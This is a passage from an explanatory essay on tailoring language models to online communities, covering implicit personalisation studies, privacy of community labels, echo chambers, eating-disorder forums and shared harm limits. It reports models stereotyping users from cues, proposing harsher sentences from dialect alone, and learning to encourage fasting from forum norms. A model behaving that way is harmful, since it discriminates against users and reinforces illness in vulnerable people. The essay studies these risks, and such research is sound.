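| The user chooses | The community's name appeals to someone who would reject many of its answers | The user, who can see the choice and change it |
| The platform uses its records | The system treats taking part as agreeing | Critics, former members and people who joined for another reason |
| The model infers | The system treats a way of writing as a sign of membership | Outsiders who sound like members, and members who don't |

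Letting users choose a community gives them the most control, but they can't infer much from a name such as r/Conservative about what a model has learned from the forum's votes. Someone who likes the forum's views on tax may be surprised by the model's answers about marriage. People who never open the settings still get the general model.

Activity records are more reliable evidence of which communities someone has visited than of what they think. A liberal who argues in r/Conservative every day looks like one of its most committed members. Someone who left a religious forum after losing their faith could keep getting answers tailored to its members until the record changed.

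Inferring a user's community takes no effort from the user, but when the community is small, most of the errors are non-members wrongly placed in it. Suppose 50 of a platform's 1,000 users belong to a community, and the model classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members correctly. It will place 45 members and 95 non-members in the community, so about two-thirds of the people it places there don't belong.

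### Models that adapt to an unstated background

Language models already adjust their answers to people who haven't said who they are, which researchers call implicit personalisation. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for this. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of matched conversations. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a cue linked to a race, gender or age group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games. In the other, neutral details replaced the cues. Neither version named the user's group, and both ended with a request for five film recommendations.

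The researchers tried nine types of cue on each of five models, and the films changed significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations. Cues linked to Black users and to children changed the films on all five models, while cues linked to White users changed them on none. One possible explanation is that the models' default films already match what they associate with White users.

The models in the experiment may have worked out who the user was, or they may have responded only to the topic, since anyone who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black families. Yan and colleagues say that their design can't separate the two explanations, but the user gets the altered list in both cases.

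Results for speech models are another reason for caution. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models' answers fitted child speakers better when questions were spoken rather than written, by an average of 61.1 points, but fitted adults worse, by 47.2 points. The paper suggests that training on speech made the models more conversational with everyone, which happened to suit the children. A test with only child speakers would have made it look as if the models had recognised the speakers as children.

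A user's political views can affect a model's answers on other subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, opinions on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the US. They supplied these four opinions through custom instructions or memory, without naming a party, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new conversations.

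The answers for the Republican profile referred more often to the economy and local matters, and those for the Democratic profile to democracy and global matters. Answers given without a profile were most similar to those given when the Democratic profile was in the custom instructions. The analysis was done by hand on eight questions, so it can illustrate the effect but not measure its size.

Inferred background can also affect more serious decisions than film choices. Yan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and others in which dialect alone led models to propose harsher criminal sentences and less prestigious jobs in hypothetical cases.

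Telling a model to ignore the user's background is an unreliable remedy. On Mistral 7B, that instruction moved the films slightly towards the cue in three of six tests. Yan and colleagues had more success removing the pattern linked to a cue from the model's internal state, but this was hard to do selectively. It significantly reduced films linked to one characteristic while leaving those linked to another unchanged in only three of 18 tests.

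### What a community label reveals

A system that stores no individual preferences can still expose people, because a user's community label may be sensitive. More than half of ComPRed's forums concern politics, gender or sexuality, and its finance forums divide people partly by income. Suppose 1% of a platform's users have an eating disorder, compared with 60% of the members of one support forum. Anyone who learns that a user belongs to that forum can raise their estimate of the chance that the user has an eating disorder from 1% to 60%, even if the user has never voted there or mentioned their health.

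Kumar and colleagues avoided storing individual preferences by using vote totals, but a deployed system has to link each user to a group. It might record the group in the user's account or log which community's adapter it loaded. A partner who borrows the user's phone might also guess the group from the system's answers.

Deleting stored labels helps only if the system also stops inferring them. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (2024) lists studies going back to 2010 in which software inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location or personality from text. An inferred label can also be wrong, and a false record that someone is gay or ill may harm that person as much as a true one.

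Users can't easily predict what a system will save. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated their chosen opinions to ChatGPT up to ten times, it saved nothing. After a longer discussion, it saved a paragraph saying that the user strongly supported abortion rights. It then immediately saved a one-sentence statement about diversity programmes, but in the Republican account it saved nothing from 11 messages supporting gun rights.

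Keeping the label on the user's device, or deleting it after each conversation, would reduce the exposure. Broader labels would too, but a model given only the label "health forum" can't follow the norms of a particular forum.

### Users who belong to several communities

The nurse in Leeds belongs to a cycling forum, a union and several demographic groups. A system could choose one community for each question, such as the cycling forum for a question about gears. But a question about returning to work after a cycling accident concerns both the forum and the union. The system could instead blend their predictions:

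$$P(y\mid x,u)=\sum_c w_c\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

Here $P(y\mid x,u)$ is the predicted chance that user $u$ prefers answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P(y\mid x,c)$ is the share of community $c$ that prefers it. The weight $w_c$ sets how much community $c$ counts for this user, and the weights add up to 1. If 90% of the forum and 30% of the union prefer a short answer, equal weights give 60%. A blend lies between the figures for the separate communities, but the figure for people who belong to both may fall outside that range. For example, only 20% of the union's cyclists might want a short answer, because they are the ones dealing with insurance claims.

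Treating every combination of communities as its own community would avoid this problem but require far more data. The 187 forums in ComPRed form 17,391 pairs, and Reddit's vote totals don't show which voters belong to both forums in a pair.

A cue's effect can depend on the other cues in the conversation. When Yan and colleagues put two kinds of cue in one conversation, the films changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each cue alone. In Llama 3 8B, replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of films with racially stereotyped associations by 26 percentage points when the other cues suggested a woman, but by only 10 when they suggested a man. Few such interactions were statistically reliable, and they differed between models.

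Lin and Wei propose describing each individual as a combination of communities. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B on their Reddit community data and tested how well it predicted individuals' answers in SocioBench, a benchmark built from an international social survey. They compared it with two prompting methods, one that used the same prompt for everyone and one that described the individual's demographic background.

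Lin and Wei report that the community-tuned model consistently beat the individual prompt, but they don't claim that it consistently beat the one-size-fits-all prompt. The community model also had extra training that the other methods did not, so its gain might come from training on opinion prediction in general rather than from the community profiles. A fairer test would include a pooled model trained on the same Reddit data without the profiles.

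Community tuning worked better in most subject areas than giving a model past statements from people with the same demographic characteristics, but the past statements worked better on social inequality. Combining the two methods did not consistently improve the results.

Finally, Lin and Wei compared profiles containing one characteristic with a profile that combined them. The combined profile was generally the most accurate, and which characteristic mattered most depended on the subject. Religion was important for questions about citizenship, for example, and social status for questions about the role of government. This supports using several memberships at once. But the characteristics were demographic, while the training data came from forums, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could combine a person's memberships of a cycling forum and a union.

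The single-characteristic and combined profiles led to the same answer less than half the time. Lin and Wei interpret this as individuals negotiating a position among conflicting influences. However, both sets of answers are model predictions, and language models typically get only 30% to 40% of SocioBench answers right, so the two sets would often differ through error alone.

### Whether community answers narrow what members hear

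One objection to fitting answers to a group is that it creates an echo chamber, in which people mostly hear opinions they already share. A community model could offer a narrower range of views than the community itself. In a forum where 90% of members prefer answer A, a reader can scroll down to a reply defending B, but a model that follows the majority gives only A. But a single model for everyone might give A to the whole population. Community models can therefore reduce the range of answers each person hears while increasing the range across society.

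The evidence that models give different groups different answers is stronger than the evidence that this changes people's views. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found differences in emphasis but did not test their effect on users. They cite research in which people using search tools based on language models looked for information more selectively and became more polarised. This happened even with models designed to be neutral, so community tuning may not be the main cause.

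In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of personalisation in a randomised trial at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire.

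Personalisation did not significantly affect how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they said they disclosed, or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted in a test about new uses for a household object. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

Some other measures did change. The number of personal details people shared grew faster with the version that remembered earlier conversations. After the first session, both personalised groups were also less willing to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations, though the gap later narrowed. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive for a chatbot to know about them so soon. This can't explain the result for the memory version, which had nothing to remember on the first day. A better explanation,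 given in a footnote, is that both personalised versions had different instructions from the ordinary one.

People can also hear a narrower range of opinions if they consult fewer people. Participants who used the memory version or the ordinary chatbot became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those in the questionnaire group remained as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. Using a chatbot at all may therefore matter more than personalisation, but the trial had no group without a chatbot to confirm this. The trial also didn't use community labels or measure the range of opinions people heard, so the echo-chamber objection to community models is still largely conjecture.

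### Harmful norms and eating-disorder forums

The objection that a model will learn harmful norms has stronger support, because the method is meant to learn a community's norms. Gerard and Volkova say that DGRO, which learns from the responses a community leaves up, will reproduce harmful norms and misinformation by design. Any correction has to come from outside the method, for example by filtering the data or adding safety checks afterwards.

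Other researchers have tuned models on text from dieting and body-image communities and given them an eating-disorder questionnaire. The answers expressed unhealthy beliefs and differed according to the community's level of risk. This is evidence that models can learn such beliefs, though it doesn't show how often a tuned chatbot would harm someone.

DGRO's win rates don't measure harm either, because its judges compared answers for relevance and authenticity. In a forum where members praise fasting, a warm reply with fasting tips could win on both, so a higher win rate might mean the model had become better at encouraging the illness.

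Eating-disorder forums are the hard case because a general model can do harm there too. Gerard and Volkova cite earlier work in which general models often wrote replies that members found inauthentic or harmful. Suppose a recovery forum bans calorie counts and body weights because they distress members. A general model might include both in a meal plan, while a model tuned on the forum would probably leave them out.

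If members of another forum praised each other for eating less, the same training method would teach the model to praise users for it too, because the method does not distinguish protective norms from dangerous ones. Members who want to recover may be among those at greatest risk, since the system would match them to the community they are trying to leave.

### Limits shared by all communities

One reply to both objections is to allow personalisation only within limits that apply to everyone. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM project, and three co-authors discussed this approach in 2024 in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*. An earlier version of the paper described three levels, in which governments set some limits, organisations add their own, and users personalise within both.

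Applied to communities, a limit could take this form:

$$\max_y\; r_c(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x,y)\le t$$

The score $r_c(x,y)$ estimates how much community $c$ would like answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The estimated harm $h(x,y)$ and the highest permitted harm $t$ are the same for every community. Suppose a member of the forum that praises fasting says that they are struggling, and the system considers three replies:

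| Reply | Forum's score | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tips for fasting longer | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sympathy in the forum's own style and a suggestion to see a clinician | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A standard helpline message | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Without a limit, the system gives the fasting tips. It gives the sympathetic reply when $t$ is 0.3 and the helpline message when $t$ is 0.05. A moderate limit blocks the dangerous answer and still lets the forum influence the reply, but under a very strict one, every community gets the same message.

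The estimate of harm can also be wrong. Aquilina and colleagues found that language models often overestimated distress in posts where the community saw little. If a harm score had the same bias, a system using it could respond to ordinary complaints with a helpline number.

Researchers could test such limits by adapting the design of *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The paper runs the same 3,298 test items with a matching identity profile, a mismatched one or none, and varies the earlier conversation separately. If a limit works, prohibited answers should be no more common with a matching profile than without one.

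A visible community setting would help users notice and correct a wrong label, but the correction has to change what the model does. Deleting a stored label leaves other cues about the user's community in the conversation, and telling the model to ignore them can fail. A system could show users its answers to the same question with and without the community setting, so that they can see its effect.

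Users should also be able to leave a community and return to the general model without giving a reason. This protects people who recognise that the answers don't suit them, but it is less help to someone whose eating disorder makes advice about fasting welcome. The right to leave therefore can't replace a limit.

Giving several perspectives in one answer could address the echo-chamber objection more directly. For example, the member of a religious forum who has lost their faith could get practical advice as well as the forum's preferred answer. But answers would be longer, and someone would have to choose which perspectives to include. Mixed answers also work poorly for fasting tips, which remain dangerous beside a warning. None of the experiments above tested whether mixed answers broaden what people hear.

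Those experiments also do not compare community models with and without a shared limit. Akbulut and colleagues argue from their null results that researchers should test assumptions about harm before developers design safeguards around them. In their trial, for example, a rule against remembering earlier conversations would not have stopped people from feeling closer to the chatbot over time.

### Who sets the limits

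Kirk and her co-authors left open who should decide the bounds. Whoever decides needs strong authority, because shared bounds can override a community's preferences, and members can't avoid them by switching communities.

A company can enforce a limit, but users did not choose the company to represent them. Even an elected government could, if it restricts discussion of homosexuality, set limits that remove the answers members of a gay support forum most need. A random panel of the public would include few people with an eating disorder. The leaders of a forum that praises fasting would know its members well, but the limit is partly meant to restrain those leaders' influence.

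Coyne's proposal to split a judgement into parts would help with some of this. Clinicians can assess whether a type of reply makes an eating disorder worse. Current and former members can say which safety messages stop people from asking for help. Former members are especially important because they are missing from a forum's recent votes and comments. But both kinds of evidence would still leave open how much risk to accept in exchange for a reply that members will listen to.

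A developer could give that decision to a panel of clinicians and current and former members, agree to follow its rulings, publish its reasons and let users appeal. This would give the people most affected more influence than an internal company policy. But if the developer picks the panel, it also decides which members' experience counts, and a forum's members could fairly ask why they had no part in choosing the people who limit what their model can say.
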